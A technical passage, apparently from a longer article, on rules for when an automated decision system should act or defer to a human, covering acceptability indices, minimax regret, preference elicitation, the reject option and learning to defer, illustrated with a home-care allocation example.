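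Splitting a criterion shows this. Suppose the programme replaces need with two criteria, physical need and social need, and each applicant has the same score on both. The facts about the applicants haven't changed, but uniform sampling over four criteria gives the two kinds of need half the weight on average, where need used to get a third. A's acceptability rises from 40 to 68 per cent. Splitting expected benefit instead cuts it to 20 per cent.

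| How the designers set up the sampling | A first | B first | With a 65% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weightings of three criteria | 40% | 60% | ask a human |
| Each weight between 0.2 and 0.5 | 30% | 70% | choose B |
| Need split into two identical criteria | 68% | 32% | choose A |
| Benefit split into two identical criteria | 20% | 80% | choose B |
| Need scale extended, halving the need scores | 22% | 78% | choose B |

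Unlike the unanimity test over the full set, acceptability depends on how criteria are split and scaled. In the last row, the designers extend the need scale to cover people in far greater need than any of the applicants, which halves each applicant's need score. A given weight on need now represents a weaker preference for helping the neediest applicants, but the computer draws it just as often as before.

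If the scale for each criterion runs from the worst option on the list to the best, adding an option can change the endpoints and shift every option's acceptability. Tervonen warns analysts against arbitrary scaling for this reason. In simulated group decisions, Vetschera and colleagues found many cases in which removing an option changed how the group ranked two others.

An elevator-planning study in Tervonen's thesis shows one way to handle overlapping criteria. It compared ten elevator systems for an office building on cost, floor area and four measures of passenger service, such as average waiting time and average journey time. The four service measures were so closely correlated that they amounted to almost a single criterion, but sampling weights uniformly would have given them two thirds of the total weight on average. The analysts therefore required cost and floor area to have at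 least a tenth of the weight each. This correction was reasonable, but it was also a judgement about how much the interests of the building's owner should count against those of its users.

A programme can give the shares a clearer meaning by sampling from people's actual answers. If it uses the nurse's need-heavy weighting, the planner's benefit-heavy one and the third person's (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), B wins under two of the three, so B's acceptability is 67 per cent and the system acts. This figure is the share of people consulted whose weights favour B, and the threshold works like the majority required in a vote. Like a vote, the figure ignores how strongly each person's weights favour an option. The third person's weights favour B by only 0.01, but they count as much as the nurse's, which favour A by 0.09.

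If several weightings are permissible and none is correct, an option with very high acceptability is roughly what Hájek and Rabinowicz call "almost better". That gives the system some reason to prefer the option, but it doesn't show that a person who chose differently would be making a mistake.

Despite these problems, a cautious designer could still use the index by calculating it under several defensible ways of listing the criteria and sampling the weights, and letting the system act only if the same option passes the threshold each time. In the home-care case the system would then ask an official, because the table shows one win for A, three for B and one deferral. If B had scored 95 per cent or more under every set-up, the decision would be much safer to automate.

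### Sampling the scores as well

Some versions of SMAA also use a different curve each time to convert raw figures into scores, because the curve's shape reflects value judgements such as how much each extra month of waiting should add. Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, found that an apparently neutral way of generating these curves can reverse the result.

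The simplest method takes the distinct raw figures on a criterion, draws a random number for each, sorts the numbers and assigns them to the figures in the same order. Higher figures always get higher scores, which seems to be all the designer assumed, but the method also spaces the scores about evenly, however unevenly the raw figures are spread. If most options have low raw figures, scores rise steeply across the crowded lower part of the range and level off at the top, so the best options get very similar scores even if their raw figures are far apart.

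Dias and Vetschera tested an alternative that gives one of the intermediate figures a random score between those of the two ends, then repeats the step within each smaller interval. It chooses figures in sparse regions more often and corrects for those that don't lie halfway between their neighbours. They applied both methods to a ranking of 20 countries' university systems on four criteria, fixing each weight at a quarter and drawing 10,000 curves per criterion.

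With the simple method, the United Kingdom came first in about 76 per cent of draws and Germany in 24 per cent. The corrected method reversed these figures. The United Kingdom was among the best on two criteria where most countries had low figures, but it was behind Germany, and the flattened curves had hidden much of Germany's lead. A system with a 65 per cent threshold would have acted on either result, choosing a different country depending on the method.

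The corrected method also produced a wider range of ranks for 12 of the 20 countries. Dias and Vetschera count this as an advantage, because the simple method made some possible ranks look impossible. Adding evenly spaced figures to the simple method would also have removed its bias, but the curves would all have been nearly straight and similar. A designer who did that would make the options look more secure than they are.

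### How well acceptability predicts a person's choice

Researchers have tested acceptability mainly by simulation. They invent a decision problem and a person with known weights, give the method partial or no information about those weights, and check how good its choice is by that person's standards.

Calder (2013), in *Player performance evaluation in rugby using Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis*, did this for problems with 9 or 19 options and 10 or 20 criteria. Calder measured *utility loss*, the gap in utility between the person's best option and the chosen one, as a share of the gap between the person's best and worst options. Choosing the best option gives a loss of 0, and choosing at random gives an average loss of 0.5.

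With no information about the person's weights, most versions of the method lost between 0.35 and 0.40 on average by choosing the option with the highest acceptability. Calder describes this as only slightly better than a random guess. When each weight could vary over 80 per cent of its full range, most versions lost less than 0.2, and at 50 per cent most lost less than 0.1.

In a larger experiment of 192,000 runs, Calder kept the ranges at half their full width. The version with full probability distributions for the uncertain scores lost 0.06 on average, and its median loss was zero, so it found the person's best option at least half the time. When Calder added larger errors to the assessments of the options, the average loss rose to 0.13. Avoiding such errors mattered more than the choice of SMAA version. *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (Durbach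 and Calder, 2016) also reports fairly good accuracy with limited information about preferences.

These results are encouraging only for a programme that has already narrowed W. They are also somewhat optimistic, because Calder built each narrowed range around the person's true weight, whereas a real programme could narrow W wrongly and exclude the weights of the people it serves. However, the averages cover every case. A system with a threshold would act only when one option was well ahead, and its average loss on those cases could be considerably lower.

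Vetschera's simulation compared several ways of turning the shares into a full ranking by how closely each result matched the person's true ranking. The size of W mattered far more than the method. In a regression, moving from a very small set of weightings to the full set lowered the correlation with the true ranking by about 0.35, while switching methods changed it by about 0.02 at most. Averaging the sampled weightings and ranking the options by that average did about as well as the methods based on acceptability. A single average weighting may be enough if a designer wants only a best guess at what someone would choose. Acceptability is more useful for a deferral rule because it also indicates how contested the guess is.

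Vetschera also found that accurate new information quite often made the estimated ranking worse. The home-care case shows how this can happen. Suppose an older person's family would use the need-heavy weighting, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which favours A. Accurate information that each of their weights lies between 0.2 and 0.5 raises B's acceptability from 60 to 70 per cent. Narrowing W usually helps, but here it would lead a system with a 65 per cent threshold to stop asking and choose B, against the family's values.

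*Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) compares several simpler rules for cases in which people can only rank the criteria. One rule uses the weighting at the centre of the set that the ranking allows, which for three criteria is about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). If need comes first and waiting time last, this weighting puts A ahead by 0.12, in line with A's acceptability of 92 per cent. In *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, Sarabando and Dias tested new rules for cases in which people can only rank both the criteria and the options on each criterion, and found that they gave a good approximation.

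Evidence from real choices is scarcer. Durbach (2009), in *The use of the SMAA acceptability index in descriptive decision analysis*, used acceptability to model what shoppers buy, assuming that their judgements of products are fairly stable while their preferences vary as if at random. Durbach tested the model on two surveys that followed European markets for everyday consumer goods over time. Products with higher acceptability tended to gain in relative purchase frequency over six months. This suggests that the index tracks something about real preferences, at least among shoppers choosing for themselves, but it doesn't show that an acceptability of 70 per cent corresponds to 70 per cent of people preferring an option.

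A programme could check that correspondence for its own decisions. It could ask a sample of older people, relatives and care staff for their weights, apply those weights to past cases, and group the cases by the acceptability the system calculated. If about 70 per cent of the respondents' weights favoured the leading applicant in cases where the system had calculated 70 per cent, the programme could explain to the public what the threshold means. If only half did, the designers would need to change how the system samples weights.

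## Using possible loss to decide whether to act or ask

Even a well-calibrated acceptability index doesn't measure how far the leading option falls behind when it loses. With each weight between 0.2 and 0.5, B comes first under 70 per cent of weightings, and it would still do so if the gaps between A's and B's scores were a hundred times smaller. A rule based on *regret*, the value lost by choosing one option when another would have scored higher, takes the size of these gaps into account. The system acts if the most it could lose is small enough to accept, and otherwise asks.

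### Pairwise, maximum and minimax regret

Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, build the measure in three steps. The *pairwise regret* of choosing x instead of y is y's largest lead over x anywhere in W:

R(x, y) = max [V(y; w) − V(x; w)], over every w in W

The *maximum regret* of x is the largest of these losses, whichever rival causes it:

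MR(x) = max R(x, y), over every option y

*Minimax regret* is the lowest maximum regret that any option achieves:

MMR = min MR(x), over every option x

The largest lead always occurs at a corner of W, so in the home-care case the system only has to compare totals at six weightings.

| Choice | Most it could lose to A | Most it could lose to B | Most it could lose to C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
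| A | – | 0.15 | nothing | 0.15 |
| B | 0.09 | – | nothing | 0.09 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.33 | – | 0.33 |

B has the lowest maximum regret. Under every weighting in W, it scores at most 0.09 below the best alternative. The system therefore gives B the place if the programme sets a tolerance of 0.10, and defers if the tolerance is 0.05. Under the unanimity rule, it would defer in both cases because the weightings disagree.

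### What this adds to counting weightings

One rival in the earlier example has scores that differ from B's by only a hundredth as much as A's do. Against this rival, B still wins under 70 per cent of weightings and the corners still rank the two differently, but B's maximum regret is only 0.0009. The system can give B the place without asking an official about a difference that no assessor could measure.

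Near-copies of an option don't distort regret the way they distort shares. When F, who is almost identical to B, joined the list, B's acceptability fell from 70 to about 39 per cent, but B's maximum regret stayed at 0.09 because F never leads B by more than 0.003.

Minimising maximum regret can also lead to a compromise. A system that did this would give the place to E, the applicant who is close to first under every weighting but doesn't lead under any. E's maximum regret is 0.085, which is lower than B's.

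As with unanimity, a single extreme weighting can determine the result of this measure. If somebody persuaded the programme to add (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to W, B's maximum regret would rise from 0.09 to 0.27, even if hardly anyone held that view. A designer could guard against this by combining regret with acceptability, for example by letting the system act when the possible loss is small, or when it is moderate and nearly all the weightings agree.

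### Why the losses need a common scale

B's possible loss of 0.09 and A's possible loss of 0.15 come from different weightings, so comparing them requires a common scale, just as averaging the weightings does. If someone multiplies the need-heavy totals by ten, as before, every ranking and every share stays the same. But B's possible loss rises to 0.9 while A's remains 0.15, so A becomes the safer choice. Because 0.15 is still above a tolerance of 0.10, a system with that tolerance defers instead of choosing B.

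Braziunas and Boutilier fix the scale by giving the best possible outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. Weights that sum to 1 do the same for the home-care totals, since an applicant with top scores on everything gets 1 under any weighting. This scale makes sense when one person is unsure of their own weights. It is harder to defend when comparing the nurse's weights with the planner's, because the difference between the worst applicant and the best may not matter equally to both.

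People also need a concrete interpretation of the tolerance so they can debate it. At the corner where B loses most, waiting time has a weight of 0.3, so a loss of 0.09 equals 0.3 of the waiting scale. If that scale covers two years, choosing B could be as bad as disregarding about seven months of someone's wait. A's possible loss of 0.15 is equivalent to disregarding a year. Seven months might be acceptable when deciding who gets a phone call first this afternoon but not when deciding who gets the only care place, so a programme should set a separate tolerance for each kind of decision.

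### Asking one question instead of handing over the case

When the possible loss is too high, the system doesn't have to hand over the whole decision. It can ask a person one question about a trade-off, remove the weightings that conflict with the answer, and check again. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, describe a procedure of this kind:

1. Work out the maximum regret of every option.
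2. If the lowest is within the tolerance, act on that option.
3. Otherwise, take each question the system could ask and work out the minimax regret after each possible answer.
4. Ask the question whose least helpful answer still reduces minimax regret the most, unless that reduction is worth less than the cost of asking.
5. Cut W to fit the answer and return to the first step.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05. The system asks an official which of two hypothetical applicants should get the place. The two have waited equally long, but one scores 0.5 higher on need and the other scores 0.6 higher on expected benefit.

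| Official's answer | Weightings left in W | A's maximum regret | B's maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet asked | all | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The one with greater need | 0.5w₁ ≥ 0.6w₂ | 0.032 | 0.09 |
| The one with greater benefit | 0.5w₁ ≤ 0.6w₂ | 0.15 | 0.009 |

The system gives the place to A if the official favours need and to B if the official favours benefit. Either way, it needs only one answer to act, although some of the remaining weightings disagree and a unanimity rule would still defer.

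The wording of the question matters. If both differences had been 0.5, an answer in favour of need would have left A with a maximum regret of 0.05 instead of 0.032. The system could also have asked the official to choose between A and B, which would have removed all the regret, but then the official would have made the whole decision.

An answer about a trade-off can also narrow W for later applicants, which saves time. The programme should reuse the answer only if the person who gave it has the authority to set weights for other people's cases.

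Boutilier and colleagues note that their procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can stop when two questions would reduce the regret together but neither would alone. They also concede that planning for the least helpful answer may not always be appropriate. Under a deferral rule, the system would hand the whole case to the official when no question would reduce the regret enough to justify asking it.

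Some questions are much easier to answer than others. Braziunas and Boutilier distinguish *local* questions, which concern a few attributes while the rest stay fixed, from *global* questions, which describe a complete outcome. They cite research suggesting that people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at a time. In simulations of a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations, average minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even when all the questions were local. Only strategies that included global questions brought it to zero, because local questions cannot establish how much one group of attributes counts against another, which is what people disagree about in the home-care case.

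### How many questions a sequence of decisions needs

An AI agent usually makes a series of decisions, each affecting the options available later. Computer scientists model this as a *Markov decision process*, in which every action in every state earns a reward and leads, with some probability, to a new state. Someone has to specify these rewards. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) tested how precise the specification needs to be.

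The experiment used 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The system started with only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It could ask whether a reward was at least the midpoint of its remaining range, so each answer halved that range.

The best strategy based its questions on two plans, the one with the lowest maximum regret so far and the rival that would beat it by the most. It asked about rewards that were still very uncertain and that at least one of the two plans would often collect. On average, it found a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per reward. It needed more questions to prove that the plan was near-optimal, and fewer than 100 to bring maximum regret to zero.

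At that point the ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. A simpler strategy, which always asked about the widest range, cut the total width to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. The system didn't need to know most of the rewards, because most of them didn't affect which plan was best. The same should hold for value weightings. The system can act while people still disagree about much of W, as long as the disagreement doesn't affect the choice.

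Regan and Boutilier also tried a larger problem, with 900 combinations of state and action, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. Regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, and the system asked about only 12 per cent of the combinations. A system that instead chose the plan with the best worst-case total asked about 68 per cent of them and ended up with worse plans.

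A computer answered all the questions in these experiments, using rewards that the researchers had drawn at random. Unlike the computer, people sometimes hesitate, misunderstand or change their minds, so a system would probably need to ask them more questions.

### Asking people about heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people such questions. They recruited the participants through academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Another 22 people started but quit after about eight questions on average.

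Each question described the yearly results of two ways of allocating donor hearts in the United States. In one example, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call". The researchers asked about results because they think asking which of two patients should come first confuses the system's aims with the means of achieving them.

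The algorithm works in two phases. In the first, it keeps the set of weightings that fit the answers so far, finds a central one, and builds two options that are equally good under it. Whichever option the participant prefers, the answer cuts the set near its middle. This phase lasts at most 30 questions.

The second phase infers a participant's weights by finding their favourite option. Among all options whose squared scores sum to 1, the one a person likes best has scores in the same proportions as their weights. The algorithm starts with millions of candidates. The participant ranks a small random sample of them, and the algorithm discards every candidate that the ranking rules out. It repeats this process until its estimate is within 0.05 of the true weights, with both scaled so that their squares sum to 1.

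Participants answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. The researchers then gave each participant ten more comparisons. The estimated weights predicted 75.8 per cent of those answers, or 80 per cent without the "too close to call" responses. Language models that also read participants' written explanations predicted no better than the weighted sum.

| Result of the system | Average weight | Standard deviation |
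|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The standard deviations are large, so participants disagreed a good deal. Zilberstein and colleagues nevertheless averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting total. In a simulation using patient records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95 per cent of the value that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy.

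But most of that improvement didn't depend on careful weighing. A simple policy that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92 per cent. The comparison also measured performance with the averaged weights, so it doesn't show how participants whose own weights were far from the average would judge the policy. A deferral rule would have kept the 26 weightings separate and checked how much each policy could lose under any of them.

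### Why a regret bound may not carry over

Zilberstein and colleagues stopped asking questions when they knew the weights accurately enough, rather than when regret was low. They wanted weights they could reuse as patients, donors and medical practice changed, and low maximum regret over one set of options generally does not guarantee low regret over another set.

In the home-care case, B's maximum regret against A and C is 0.09. Suppose applicant G joins the list with scores of 1.0 on need, 0.2 on expected benefit and 0.7 on waiting time. Under the need-heavy weighting, G leads B by 0.16, so B no longer meets a tolerance of 0.10. A's maximum regret is still 0.15, and G's is 0.17. Adding G has changed the system's safest choice from B to A, even though the system would not choose G.

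A bound does carry over if it covers every option that could arise. For options whose squared scores sum to 1, Zilberstein and colleagues show that

maximum regret = ½ × (largest possible error in the weights)²

An error of at most 0.05 therefore corresponds to a maximum regret of 0.00125. This target is far stricter than a programme needs for one decision, and it takes more questions to reach. Regan and Boutilier's system could stop asking questions with two thirds of its uncertainty left because it had only one problem to solve.

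A home-care programme has a new list of applicants for every vacancy, so its AI system should recalculate regret each time. The calculation takes little computing time, and the system would need to ask a new question only when the remaining disagreement mattered for that list.

### A car that asks when the answer could change what it does

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies a similar idea to a simulated car on a crowded highway. The car doesn't know whether its passenger cares most about speed, a particular lane or a safe distance, so it keeps a probability for each of many possible reward functions. When the car comes up behind a slow vehicle, some functions favour overtaking and others favour braking. The car asks the passenger to choose between the two manoeuvres if it expects the answer to improve its driving by more than a threshold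 amount.

This *expected value of information* is an average, whereas maximum regret is a worst case. Suppose a home-care system gave the need-heavy and benefit-heavy weightings a probability of 0.5 each. Without asking, its best choice is B, with an average total of 0.635. If it could learn which weighting was right, it would choose the better of A and B under that weighting and get 0.68 either way. A reliable answer would therefore raise the average total by 0.045. Like averaging over the weightings, this calculation depends on probabilities that may be hard to interpret.

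Myers and colleagues had 22 people use this method and two others. In one, questions came at random. In the other, they came whenever the reward functions gave widely different values for the car's best action.

| Method | Questions | Repeated questions | Gap from preferred speed | "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the answer | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
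| Disagreement about value | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

Most of the questions asked under the disagreement-based method were repeats. Reward functions can assign different values to an action even when it ranks highest under all of them, and in that case no answer will change what the car does. However, of the five ratings that participants gave, only the rating in the table differed significantly between this method and the expected-value method.

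*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses a trigger closer to Wang's ensemble. Its robot arm has three reward models and asks a person to choose between two motions, selected so that, ideally, each model is confident about which is better but the models disagree. The robot learned tasks well in a study with 15 participants, but the participants also guided its arm and corrected its movements, so the study doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

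### When there is no settled trade-off to report

All these methods assume that the person already has a preference to report. Zilberstein and colleagues model each participant as having a "true weight vector", and Myers and colleagues told participants to express consistent preferences. Such studies can show that questions recover trade-offs people have already settled, but not how questions affect people who haven't settled them.

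Someone who is torn between A and B might answer "too close to call". The first phase of the heart-transplant algorithm treats this answer as a near-tie and keeps only the weightings under which the two totals differ by at most 0.01. The maximum regret of both A and B then falls to 0.01 or less, and the system gives one of them the place. If B turns out to have waited slightly longer, with a score of 0.65 instead of 0.6, every remaining weighting puts B first or level with A. But a person who finds the options incommensurable would still be torn after so small an improvement, so the algorithm has recorded a hard choice as a near-tie.

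Forcing an answer is no better, because an official who has to pick may choose need on Monday and benefit on Thursday, or may answer differently when the same trade-off is worded another way. The system cuts W after the first answer, without getting the second. Its maximum regret falls as much as if the official had reported a firm conviction, and the programme may then apply that answer to hundreds of applicants. The heart-transplant weights failed to predict about a quarter of the follow-up answers. Some of those misses may be slips or reflect preferences that a weighted sum can't express, but others may come from participants who formed their preferences as they answered.

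It can be reasonable for a person to make up their mind in response to a question. If the choice concerns their own life, the answer may be the kind of commitment that Chang describes. But the person has then decided only this case, and the system shouldn't treat the answer as evidence of how they would decide the next one.

A programme can reduce the risk by asking about important trade-offs twice, in different words and some weeks apart. If the answers conflict, the system should keep both sets of weightings in W. It should also offer "I can't say" as a separate answer from "they are equally good", because answering "equally good" would narrow W. If the answer is "I can't say", W would stay unchanged and the whole case would go to an official.

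## Comparison with the reject option and learning to defer

Most research on when a machine should hand over a decision is about wrong predictions, and an official who answers "I can't say" has not made one. This research has produced two main methods. The *reject option* lets a classifier give no answer when its expected error is too high. *Learning to defer* trains a system to pass a case to a given expert when the expert would probably do better, taking into account the cost of asking. A home-care programme could use both, but neither would detect that A and B present a conflict of values.

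### Answering only when confident enough

Suppose the home-care system also predicts whether an applicant will have a serious fall within a year. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing the case to a nurse costs c. If the likelier answer has probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is no greater than c. This is *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970:

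answer with the likeliest label if max P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c; otherwise reject

Here x is the information the system has about the case and y is a possible label. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system answers only if its top probability is at least 0.8. At exactly 0.8, answering and rejecting have the same expected cost. If the system puts the probability of a fall at 0.88, it answers, with an expected cost of 0.12. If it puts the probability at 0.7, answering would have an expected cost of 0.3, so it passes the case to the nurse. With two labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the system would always answer if the rejection cost were above 0.5.

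The system doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as long as it is above 0.8. This helps in practice because neural networks often estimate probabilities badly.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a system to doubt its answer, ambiguity and novelty. *Ambiguity rejection* covers cases in a region where the system cannot separate the labels. People with the same recorded history may have different outcomes because the records omit something important, such as loose carpets. Or the designers may have chosen too simple a model, such as a straight line where the true boundary is curved. More training data of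 the same kind would not fix either problem. *Novelty rejection* covers cases unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor has broken or the population has changed.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses *conformal prediction* to separate ambiguity from novelty. For each label, the system calculates the share of examples that look at least as unusual as the new case would with that label. It keeps every label whose share exceeds a chosen error level ε. If ε is 0.1, shares of 0.40 for "fall" and 0.03 for "no fall" leave only "fall", so the system gives that answer. Shares of 0.40 and 0.25 leave both labels, so the case counts as ambiguous. Shares of 0.04 and 0.03 leave neither, so the case counts as novel.

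In the version of the method with the strongest guarantee, the system keeps the true label 90 per cent of the time. The error rate among the cases it answers can be higher than 10 per cent, though. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is, so the error rate among single answers is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

If 2 per cent of sets are empty and 50 per cent contain one label, 16 per cent of the system's answers are wrong.

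### Comparing the system with the person who takes over

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection, whoever receives the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace that fixed cost with the expert's own errors. Let f be the system's prediction, M the expert's, and Y the true label. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. With a cost c for asking, the average loss to minimise is

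L = E[(1 − r) · 1{f ≠ Y} + r · (1{M ≠ Y} + c)]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The best rule for each case follows directly. The system should defer if

P(M = Y | x) − c ≥ max P(y | x)

Suppose the system gives its answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, the nurse is right in 85 per cent of similar cases, and the penalty for asking is 0.1. The system defers, because 0.85 minus 0.1 is 0.75, which exceeds 0.70. If the nurse is right only 75 per cent of the time, the system answers. Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 0.2 would reject both cases. It would accept an answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right, but the system should defer that case to a nurse who is right 99 per cent of the time if the penalty for asking is 0.05. The nurse may do better because of information the system lacks, such as what she or he notices on a home visit.

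Mozannar and Sontag note that this loss is non-convex and computationally hard to optimise. It counts mistakes, so a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show how to improve the model. Engineers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smoother substitute. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Researchers already had consistent surrogates for the reject option with two labels, but extending the same approach, with its separate classifier and rejector, to more labels could not give a consistent one.

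Mozannar and Sontag solved this by treating deferral as one more label. The model divides a total of 1 between the ordinary labels and "defer". If q is the share each one receives, the surrogate loss on a training case with true label y and expert prediction m is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The second term rewards deferral only in cases that the expert got right. At the minimum, the shares are

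q(y) = P(y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x)) and q(defer) = P(M = Y | x) / (1 + P(M = Y | x))

The denominators are equal, so "defer" gets the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the system's best label. With label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an expert who is right 85 per cent of the time, the shares are about 0.38 and 0.16 for the labels and 0.46 for "defer", so the system defers.

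Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, an expert labels the larger of two groups perfectly, and the classifier can only draw straight boundaries. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and fails to separate the classes within either. With joint training, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

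### More experts, paid advice and language-model agents

By 2026 researchers had extended the same framework well beyond one classifier and one expert. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) train several classifiers together with a router that chooses among them. In their *cascade* version, each stage either answers or passes the case to a more accurate stage with a higher penalty. The loss is the total penalty for the stages used, plus 1 if the answer is wrong.

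Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, also let the system choose what extra information the expert gets. They show that a plausible surrogate loss can lead the system to choose the wrong expert. Suppose consulting the first expert gives a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while consulting the second gives a loss of 0.20 either way. The system should consult the first expert and give them no extra information. But a surrogate that multiplies a term for choosing the expert by a term for choosing the information can rate the two experts at 0.60 and 0.40 and pick the second, because it counts the high loss from information the system would never have given the first.

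Agents built on language models make many decisions in a row, and often defer to a larger model instead of a person. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small model that proposes each action and a large model that takes over when the small one is too uncertain. On 400 household tasks in a text simulation, an agent with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one completed 80.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone. In the paper's experiments, deferring about 15 per cent of decisions was enough to match the large model's performance.

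Handing over steps at random, at a similar rate, gave 77.0 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the large model occasionally, and the figures are too imprecise to show clearly how much choosing when to hand over added. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold so that the large model would take over a chosen number of times per task.

The timing of deferral matters more for an agent than for a classifier. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats deferral as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which the agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed and chooses at each step whether to continue or hand over. Waiting gives it more evidence, but by then it may have done something irreversible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adds that two agents can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would let one succeed and nothing would help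 the other. The agent should therefore estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, as well as how likely failure is. Timing also matters when values disagree, because an agent that notices the conflict between A and B only after telling A's family the good news is too late to defer on whether to tell them.

### One set of trade-offs, fixed in advance

All these methods minimise a single expected loss or apply a single threshold that somebody has to choose before the system runs. A rejection cost of 0.2 makes one wrong answer as bad as five referrals. Counting every mistake as 1 makes a missed fall as bad as a false alarm. Mozannar and Sontag's framework allows other losses, so the designers could count a missed fall ten times as heavily, but the system would then apply that ratio to everyone.

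The loss also needs a right answer. The programme can wait a year to see who falls, but the designers have to define the right answer for the care place themselves. The obvious definition is the applicant with the highest total under a chosen weighting.

With equal weights and exact scores, B has the higher total, so B is the right answer with probability 1. Chow's rule would therefore not defer, however small the penalty for deferring. With the need-heavy weighting, A is the right answer, also with probability 1. A system trained with learning to defer would not defer either, because no expert can improve on a system that is always right by its own definition. The case also does not count as ambiguous or novel, because the scores determine the label and the programme may have handled hundreds of similar pairs.

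A designer could try to apply Chow's rule to the disagreement by treating the weighting as unknown. If the designer assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of the need-heavy and benefit-heavy weightings, A and B are each the right answer with probability 0.5, and the system rejects. Like averaging over the weightings, this makes sense only if a correct weighting exists.

For two labels, though, Chow's rule is a test for disagreement between weightings. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that a system can reproduce it with two classifiers that weigh errors differently. When c is 0.2, one classifier treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed fall, so it predicts a fall only if the probability is above 0.8. The other treats a missed fall as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it predicts a fall if the probability is above 0.2. The system answers only when the two classifiers agree,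 and otherwise rejects.

This closely resembles a unanimity rule, but the classifiers' disagreement disappears once the prediction is certain. If it is certain that someone will fall, the system can avoid both kinds of error, however the classifiers weigh them. The conflict between A and B remains even when the scores are exact, because either choice gives something up.

### Four cases

Uncertain predictions and disagreement between weightings can occur separately or together. In the table, the weightings agree if they would all lead to the same choice of applicant once the scores were known.

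| Scores | Weightings | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Agree | B against C, with exact scores | Give B the place |
| Uncertain | Agree | B against H, who has the same need and wait but a doubtful expected benefit | Improve the estimate, or ask whoever predicts benefit best |
| Certain | Disagree | A against B, with exact scores | Ask someone with authority over the trade-off |
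| Uncertain | Disagree | A against B, when A's expected benefit could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 | Check the estimate if that is cheap, then ask about values only if the weightings still disagree |

Under any weighting that gives benefit some weight, the place should go to whichever of B and H would benefit more. A physiotherapist might be able to determine which one that is, whereas a debate about priorities would not help. When the scores for A and B are exact, a physiotherapist cannot improve the predictions.

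When A's expected benefit is uncertain, checking it before deferring to an official can save the official's time. Suppose each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If A's expected benefit turns out to be 0.7 or more, A comes first or joint first under every weighting, and nobody has to weigh need against benefit. Below 0.7, the weightings disagree. If the estimate could only lie between 0.2 and 0.6, no result would make the weightings agree, so a system that required unanimity could defer to the official without checking.

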